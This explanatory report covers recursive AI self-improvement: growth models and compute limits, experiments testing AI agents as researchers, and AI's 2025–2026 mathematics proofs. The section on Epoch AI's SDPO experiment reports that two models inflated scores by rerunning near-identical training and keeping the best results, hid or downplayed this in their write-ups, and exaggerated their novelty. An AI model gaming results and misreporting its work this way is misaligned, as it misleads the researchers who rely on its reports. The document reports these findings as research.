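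The longest wait is for training a new model, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to shorten it. A company can keep improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, or it can find more efficient training methods. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same level, a 90-day run takes nine days.

A company that stops a training run after nine days can start using the new model almost three months sooner, but using the new method for the full 90 days would produce a better one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such waits would slow progress, or of how much workarounds could help.

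### Cheaper AI researchers or more capable ones?

Until AI can do every part of the research, the tasks that only people can do are also a bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models research as a large set of tasks and separates two ways AI can improve. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A model that starts writing better code with the same computing power has improved in efficiency.

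In this model, neither kind of improvement can sustain an acceleration alone. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks left to people eventually limit the research. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor can make research at most this many times as fast as people working alone:

1 ÷ (1 − *α*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how well work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, which makes the maximum about six times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90% of them. But if AI only learns to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power over all of them.

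Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return, which must be above 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research effort, measured by the staff of leading companies, about 2.4-fold, which on a logarithmic scale gives a return of 1.07.

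Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli credits a little under half of the time horizon's growth to better software and the rest to growing training compute. The resulting return for capability is 3.45.

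On these figures, the tasks AI cannot do are less of an obstacle than the cost of running AI on the tasks it can do. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published estimates:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns are above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
| Only capability improves too slowly | 7% |
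| Both improve too slowly | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ by more than a factor of ten. One estimate, implied by the work of Gundlach and colleagues, puts the gains that do not depend on training scale at only about 9% a year. If efficiency grew that slowly, its return would be about 0.1 and progress would fade quickly.

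The model's return for capability may be too high, because AI could master METR's longest tasks without learning to choose good questions. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and to train new models, which may be the tightest limits. It cannot describe what happens after full automation, because it assumes people always do some tasks.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use the term *growth spurts* for the short bursts of progress that occur when AI improves only part of the work.

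Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. When AI halves the cost of that process, the total falls from $100 million to $75 million, so training becomes 33% more efficient. The next halving makes it 20% more efficient, and the one after that only 11%. Even if AI keeps halving the cost of that process at the same rate, the total can never fall below $50 million. Progress picks up again only if AI learns to improve the other process too.

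The first spurts of progress will probably come where results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, rather than in new basic designs.

METR saw something similar in a small experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after the first few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for much longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and better models may get further before they stall. Still, measurements taken early in such a run would make the agents look much better than they were.

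### How quickly could the limits loosen?

Many of these arguments assume that a company's stock of computers stays the same, but the world's AI computing capacity is doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At this pace, capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and takes almost two years to increase tenfold.

AI could speed up this growth by earning money, because a better model brings in more revenue to buy chips, and those chips help make the next model better. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and some companies have grown much faster. Investors still fund most of AI companies' spending, so a company can buy chips before earning the money for them. A single company can also add chips faster than the total supply grows by outbidding others, but this doesn't give the industry as a whole more chips.

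Cunningham and colleagues' model adds together three kinds of feedback: one through research alone, and two through the computing power and data that revenue pays for. Progress keeps accelerating if their combined strength is above 1. By the team's own rough figures, research alone contributes about 0.6, so the other two would have to supply more than about 0.4. The measurements needed to check this do not exist, but the model shows that money could sustain an acceleration that would fade on a fixed stock of chips. That acceleration would probably be slower than one driven by research alone, because new software can be used almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years.

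AI already helps design chips and could eventually help automate their production. Chan and colleagues cite a model of the whole economy in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. But AI can design a better chip long before anyone has built enough factories to produce it in large numbers.

Chips also need data centers and electricity. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Projects canceled over three years were worth $85 billion. Growth in computing power may also slow because companies run short of electricity or capital. In the longer run, the economy may grow too slowly to pay for ever larger investments.

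A sharp break would therefore have to rely mostly on chips that already exist or will soon leave the factory. At the current pace, a company that keeps its share of the supply will have about 3.3 times as much computing power after a year, while its research labor might have grown a thousandfold. The extra labor could be enough for a sharp break if thinking can largely replace experiments. Otherwise, AI research will keep improving at roughly the pace at which new chips arrive.

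## How well do AI systems do research without human direction?

A thousandfold increase in research labor would lead to a sharp break only if the new researchers could do research, and most of the growth models start by assuming that they can. Research has at least five stages: choosing a question, designing a test, carrying it out, judging the result and writing it up. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a language model could learn by studying its own mistakes. She plans to train one copy of a model this way and another copy in the usual way. She writes and runs the code, decides whether the difference between the copies is more than luck, and explains the result to her colleagues. AI systems can already do some of this better than she can. (Epoch AI has a finer list of more than sixty tasks, with a score from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates each one.)

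### Carrying out well-defined work

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The faster program has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

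A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the original program is very inefficient, and a company's real training code is probably much less so. The difference between models also looks smaller when people work alongside them. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a training program with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

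AI is also very good at calculations in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of whose answers were easy to check but impossible to guess or look up. They collected 50, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. In one, the solver has to find a published calculation about a kind of black hole in five dimensions, rework the equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically. A co-author of the original calculation needed about a day to do this.

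OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems without hints, for less than $3 each on average. It still scored 92% without web access, which suggests it has memorized much of the physics literature. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download, scored only 54% with web access.

These problems extend known results with known methods. Many contributors wrote theirs by changing the details of a calculation in one of their own recent papers, and Chandra and colleagues advised them to publish important new results instead of submitting them. Some contributors had used AI to work out their answers, so a few answers may have leaked to AI companies. The test graded only the final answers, and *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, warns that a correct number does not prove that the argument behind it is valid.

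Still, this is strong evidence that AI can carry out difficult calculations. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach such a calculation only after they have built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something they can compute. AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel issued a public challenge for AI to do a calculation that researchers understood in principle but that seemed too much work to carry out. Claude met the challenge within a month (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*).

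### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

AI can also design its own experiments when people have set the goal. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. A method scores 0% if the strong model ends up no better than the weak model, and 100% if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

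Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97%. They used about $18,000 of computing power and 800 hours of combined working time, roughly ten times the 80 hours or so that two people working normal hours would have spent in that week. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that companies release.

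*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports another contest of this kind, on ten known faults of AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to train the faults out of a model and tested each proposal in about half an hour. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents starting ideas from humans did not help. Eight hours is a short time to invent a training method, and comparing people with the agents' best attempts favors the agents. But the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

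Earlier agents did worse on a broader task. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours on a single chip. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, the best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, while the versions companies had released scored 51.1%. The companies presumably spent far more than ten hours on theirs. An agent's model did beat the company's version on one narrow skill.

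### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to come up with the idea as well. Epoch AI chose a recent paper introducing a post-training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Without internet access, each model had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a technique that did better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with SDPO's.

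Neither model came close. Sol's technique initially appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the extra time and excluded gains that Sol had obtained by chance. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If luck typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average run by about 1.5 points, even though the method is no better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. Both models also exaggerated how new their techniques were, so a company using the models would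 have to check their work carefully.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI published its results. They had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so they only had to implement a known idea. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original paper, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Part of the models' difficulty was therefore in implementing a complicated idea, as well as in coming up with one.

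Epoch AI's test covered only one invention, and a hard one. SDPO is an idea that succeeded, and many human researchers with the same 3,000 hours of chip time would also have failed to invent anything as good. Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. If those limits applied in the test, the result may understate what the underlying model could do.

### Two open questions and six days

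The Epoch AI experiment had a clear target, a higher score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without such a target. They worked with researchers who had written two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table have changed too much for a model to handle reliably.

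An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the question from each paper but none of the findings. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional chip time and full web access. One of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing computers and wrote complete papers. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

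But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their best ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on chatbot personalities planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches in 14 hours and rejected them all. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not work, a conclusion the human reviewer called "a huge leap" from the evidence.

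Both agents also finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent its whole budget in just over two days. It still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

Two projects are too few to give a reliable success rate. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the experiment's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, and they had days for work that took the original teams months. But more time would probably not have saved these papers, because the agents did not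 use all the time and money they had.

### Judging the results and writing them up

Each agent could send its drafts to AI reviewers. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents added caveats where new experiments were needed. Since both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

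The writing was also poor. One human reviewer called it "dense and heavily hedged." Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and the main text of the paper on chatbot personalities had no figures, compared with 15 in the human version. The agents were honest, however. Their assistants invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. Sol and Fable 5 had exaggerated in Epoch AI's experiment, where they were trying to beat a score. The different goals may explain the change in behavior, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

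Some AI-written papers have satisfied human reviewers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built AI Scientist-v2, a system that comes up with ideas, tests them and writes papers. It submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference, where the reviewers did not know which papers AI had written. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana AI then withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Another conference later accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, into its main program, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

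These successes show that AI can sometimes take a project from an idea to an acceptable paper. They are much weaker evidence that the research is good. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by another committee. Kirgis and colleagues add that developers can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

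### Choosing what to work on

There is much less evidence about how well AI systems choose research questions, because people chose them in nearly all of these experiments. Anthropic has studied a smaller version of this skill, choosing the next step in an investigation. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were given the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's.

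Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With only 129 moments, chance could move either figure by about eight percentage points.

The 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Claude could often improve on those choices even if its judgment were worse overall. Claude may also prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The comparison is more useful for tracking improvement between models, but it covers only steps within investigations that a person had already decided were worth doing.

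In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes giving Claude more freedom by letting it look for problems that suited its abilities. This led him to build a set of tools for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but not very interesting to scientists, so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work toward questions that mattered to them. This is one person's experience with one kind of mathematics, but it illustrates how AI can find correct results without identifying which questions are worth answering.

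### Why quick checks matter so much

AI does best when it can find out quickly and reliably whether it has succeeded. If one idea in fifty works, an agent that tests an idea every minute has about a 91% chance of finding a good one within two hours. If each test takes a week, it will need about a year on average. Models also get the most practice at work that can be checked quickly and reliably, because companies train them on attempts that passed a check. Mathematics is an extreme case, since a computer can check a proof line by line, and AI has now proved several famous conjectures.

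This also helps explain the poor results in Epoch AI's experiment. The agents had a score to aim for, but every test required an expensive training run, and chance could hide a small improvement or make one appear where there was none. The agents in the Kirgis experiment had even less feedback, because no program could measure whether a finding would interest other researchers.

However, researchers have a practical reason to test AI on work they can grade, so such work is overrepresented among the successes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models to speed up the training of a small language model. Some attempts lasted eight days. The company is not strongly convinced that methods from such contests would help train real models.

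How much this weakness matters depends on how much of AI companies' progress comes from open-ended research and how much from improving a measured score. Kirgis and colleagues do not know the proportions. If most of the progress comes from improving scores, AI could speed up AI research a great deal while remaining a poor independent scientist.

### Is research taste a lasting gap?

Researchers call the missing ability *research taste*, meaning judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic suggests that AI may learn this, just as it learned to explain jokes after being bad at it for a while. But the company also acknowledges that more data and computing power may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

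Several measurements suggest that AI is catching up on parts of this skill. The rise from 51% to 64% in choosing the next step took about five months. Over roughly the same period, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming work at Anthropic rose from 26% to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged the work and the mix of tasks changed.

AI systems have also become better at learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models got no better at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten games. An agent that learns from failed games might also learn from failed experiments, but nobody has shown this.

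Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own work. In February, AI failed every task that one of its senior researchers tried to hand over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October, the best models met 65% of the requirements on a larger set of tasks, which included planning research projects. The tasks had changed, so the two results are not directly comparable. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

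Some weaknesses may be harder to fix. In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning. Turning it on made the literature reviews and writing much better, but the agents still committed to an approach too early and failed to start over. Research taste may also be hard to train, because a researcher can wait years to learn whether a question was worth asking. AI reviewers could provide faster feedback, but only if they can tell good research from bad.

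Research taste looks more like a lag than a permanent gap in AI ability, but most of the evidence comes from judgments smaller than choosing a research question. A better test would give several generations of models the same kind of open question and have experts grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this with newer models and more papers.

AI could transform research even if it never acquired taste. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that people could spend their time on the small part of the work that sets the direction. If that part were 5% of the work, research could go up to 20 times faster, compared with ten times in the ten-week project, as long as computing power did not run short. People would still choose the questions, so AI would not yet have the full research capability of the best scientists.

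## What happened when AI overtook researchers in mathematics?

AI overtook people at solving mathematical problems, although people still chose nearly all of the problems. In September 2025 it could help an expert through a difficult step. By the end of November 2026 it had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Mathematics is therefore the closest thing to a completed test of whether AI passes human researchers gradually or suddenly, along with theoretical computer science, which uses proofs to study what computers can and cannot do.

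| Date | What AI had done |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Reached silver-medal standard in a contest for school students |
| July 2025 | Reached gold-medal standard in the same contest |
| September 2025 | Supplied one step of an expert's proof |
| February 2026 | Probably solved at least five of ten problems that experts had already solved |
| May 2026 | Disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946 |
| Summer 2026 | Produced ten results on long-standing open problems |
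| September 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| October 6, 2026 | Produced results on 372 open problems |
| October 26, 2026 | Proved the local smoothing conjecture |
| November 6, 2026 | Proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture |
| November 20, 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician guiding the search |
| November 24, 2026 | Found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication |

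The dates from May 2026 onward are those of the announcements.

### From school contests to open problems

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was enough for a silver medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, while the student contestants had nine hours for all six. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems within the students' time limit.

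Research problems were harder. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used GPT-5 for one step of a proof about quantum computing. He had to explain why its first answer was wrong, but after a few rounds it suggested something useful. He and his co-author could probably have found the step in a week or two. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" but that it could help an expert who was stuck.

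The next month, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions that others had already published, according to the news site AIChief. In February 2026, OpenAI tried a new model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had already solved them. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct.

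In May 2026, AI for the first time settled a prominent mathematics problem that experts had been unable to solve. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that practically no improvement on a square grid was possible. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding an arrangement that gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, The Decoder reports. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called the proof the first by AI that a top mathematics journal would probably have published if people had done it alone.

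In eight months, therefore, AI went from helping an expert to settling a problem that experts could not. More successes followed quickly, which makes it less likely that the first was luck. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results ranging from group theory to cryptography. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes a "complicated mix of feelings" on finding among them a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student.

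The largest batch came on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. A typical result took about as much computing power as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At that price, all 372 results would have cost about $37,000 to $372,000.

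Some of these problems may have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Neglect cannot explain the most famous cases, which many mathematicians had worked on for decades.

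### Waves and matrices

In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is that a wave can focus very strongly only for a short time. On October 26, OpenAI published a proof of it in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture. A shape with room for a needle pointing in every direction can have zero volume, but it must have the same dimension as the space around it.

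Mathematicians had already proved special cases, settling local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI obtained the general proof on October 18. The key step in that proof was a new auxiliary equation.

The matrix result concerns matrix multiplication, one of the most common calculations in computing. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and decades of work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 on October 6, and a proof on November 24 that no method can have a lower one. For matrices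 with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 3 means a trillion steps and an exponent of 9/4 means a billion. These counts leave out constant factors, which can make such a method useless in practice.

### Three days on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers need structured data for their largest advantages. If they are right, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

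The argument turns this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at the data *T* times, its probability of answering yes is given by a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture is that whenever such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit of the data substantially influences it. If so, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential one remaining, and so on until no unread bit matters much. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer. The number of bits it must read grows as a fixed power of *T*, not exponentially.

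The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used its research system, with a non-public Anthropic model, to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The proof built on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers had proved a special case in August. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have proved the full conjecture given some more years.

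### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. There are about 280 trillion primes below ten quadrillion, for instance, and the hypothesis limits the error to roughly 100 million. A weaker result in OpenAI's October release limited it to roughly 100 trillion. (Both figures leave out smaller factors.)

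MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was therefore a collaboration in which a person gave much of the direction.

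Alpöge released 17 million lines of computer code instead of a paper. He had tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Masullo had shared his work with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. If his proof holds up, people could have settled the hypothesis without AI at about the same time.

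### How anyone knows the proofs are right

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean proofs usually rely on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have been building since 2017. Without Mathlib, an AI would first have to define prime numbers, polynomials and every other concept its proof uses, and people would have to check those definitions too.

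The day after Alpöge's announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted all 17 million lines. PSI's proof and OpenAI's proof of local smoothing also have Lean versions, and the one for OpenAI's proof was produced within a day.

Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right theorem. This check can be much less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's October result on the primes is 199 pages long, but its statement in Lean is nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function involved. Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery in that statement.

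Only 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

### A jump or a steep climb?

The timeline looks like a steep climb. Christiano's prediction that a slightly worse version would come first held up well in mathematics, but that version often came only weeks earlier.

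One example is a problem about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents are much harder to compute than a similar quantity called the determinant. One measure of the difference is the size of the table needed to express the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table as a determinant. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof from the October release that this size must grow at least as fast as *n*³. On November 23, Anthropic proved that it must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, which settled Valiant's conjecture. OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. Likewise, OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices came seven weeks before its proof that the method was the best possible.

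The release dates also make progress look more abrupt than it was. The October release contained papers dated September 23 and September 30, and PSI had told Aaronson about its proof several weeks before announcing it. Even in October, OpenAI's model produced no publishable results on about nine out of ten of the problems it was given. The October results did not include the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, although Aaronson assumes that OpenAI had tried it.

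AI's progress in mathematics was continuous, but it gave people little warning. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are two of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10% chance that AI or people would solve another of the seven by the end of 2026.

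AI's ability to find proofs probably made a sharp break. In February, AI could solve perhaps half of a set of problems that experts had already solved. By November, it was regularly settling problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But research capability also includes choosing worthwhile questions, and mathematicians had posed these ones long before. The timeline contains little evidence about whether AI could have thought of a conjecture as fruitful as Riemann's.

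No single system pulled far ahead of the others, either. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thinks the two companies' proofs of Valiant's conjecture use similar techniques. This may be because there is a natural route to the proof, or because models from different companies approach problems more similarly than one would hope.

### Catching up with the proofs

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones do. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help," according to her husband in *Shtetl-Optimized*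 (Aaronson, 2026). The paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant.

Other proofs became readable surprisingly quickly. The October release also included a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros, which would have meant that primes behave very strangely, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs within a month, one only three pages long. Ben Green of the University of Oxford worked out an especially elegant one in conversation with an OpenAI model and claimed no originality for it. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another, generally asks an AI for the main ideas of AI papers rather than reading them directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back to the AI when he gets stuck.

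The four researchers who had proved the special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture studied PSI's proof, sent comments and wrote an explanation for other experts, which was available two days after the announcement. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof and relied on Lean and on the experts who had.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's AI-written papers "a form of raw research data." OpenAI has asked outside experts to organize groups to study some of them. One paper disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, which hundreds of other papers had assumed. Two of the three experts leading the work on it had helped propose the hypothesis. They and their colleagues now have to find out which conclusions in those hundreds of papers still hold.

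### Credit and careers

A strong result can now pass almost unnoticed. In November, Yupan Liu posted a proof, found with help from AI, that certain quantum protocols are as powerful with two messages as with many. Aaronson thinks that as recently as 2025 it would have been one of the year's top results in its field, but there was so much other news that he had to remind himself it had happened.

Mathematicians who once raced to be first with a proof now seem to compete to write the shortest and simplest one, according to Quanta Magazine. It also reports that 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard suggested departments might stop requiring research plans from candidates for jobs and promotion, because research methods are changing so quickly.

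Some authors now state what AI contributed and what they did themselves. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of connections that links every point in a network, a problem researchers had worked on for decades. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas and that they had checked, simplified and clarified the result.

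Mathematicians also complain that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much help the model had with the rest. In September, critics accused the company of bullying Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on a rival solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The results can also be hard on mathematicians personally. Andrew Granville, a 64-year-old number theorist at the University of Montreal, had spent decades trying to rule out Landau-Siegel zeros and found the proof "quite emotional."

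### Did discovery wait for understanding?

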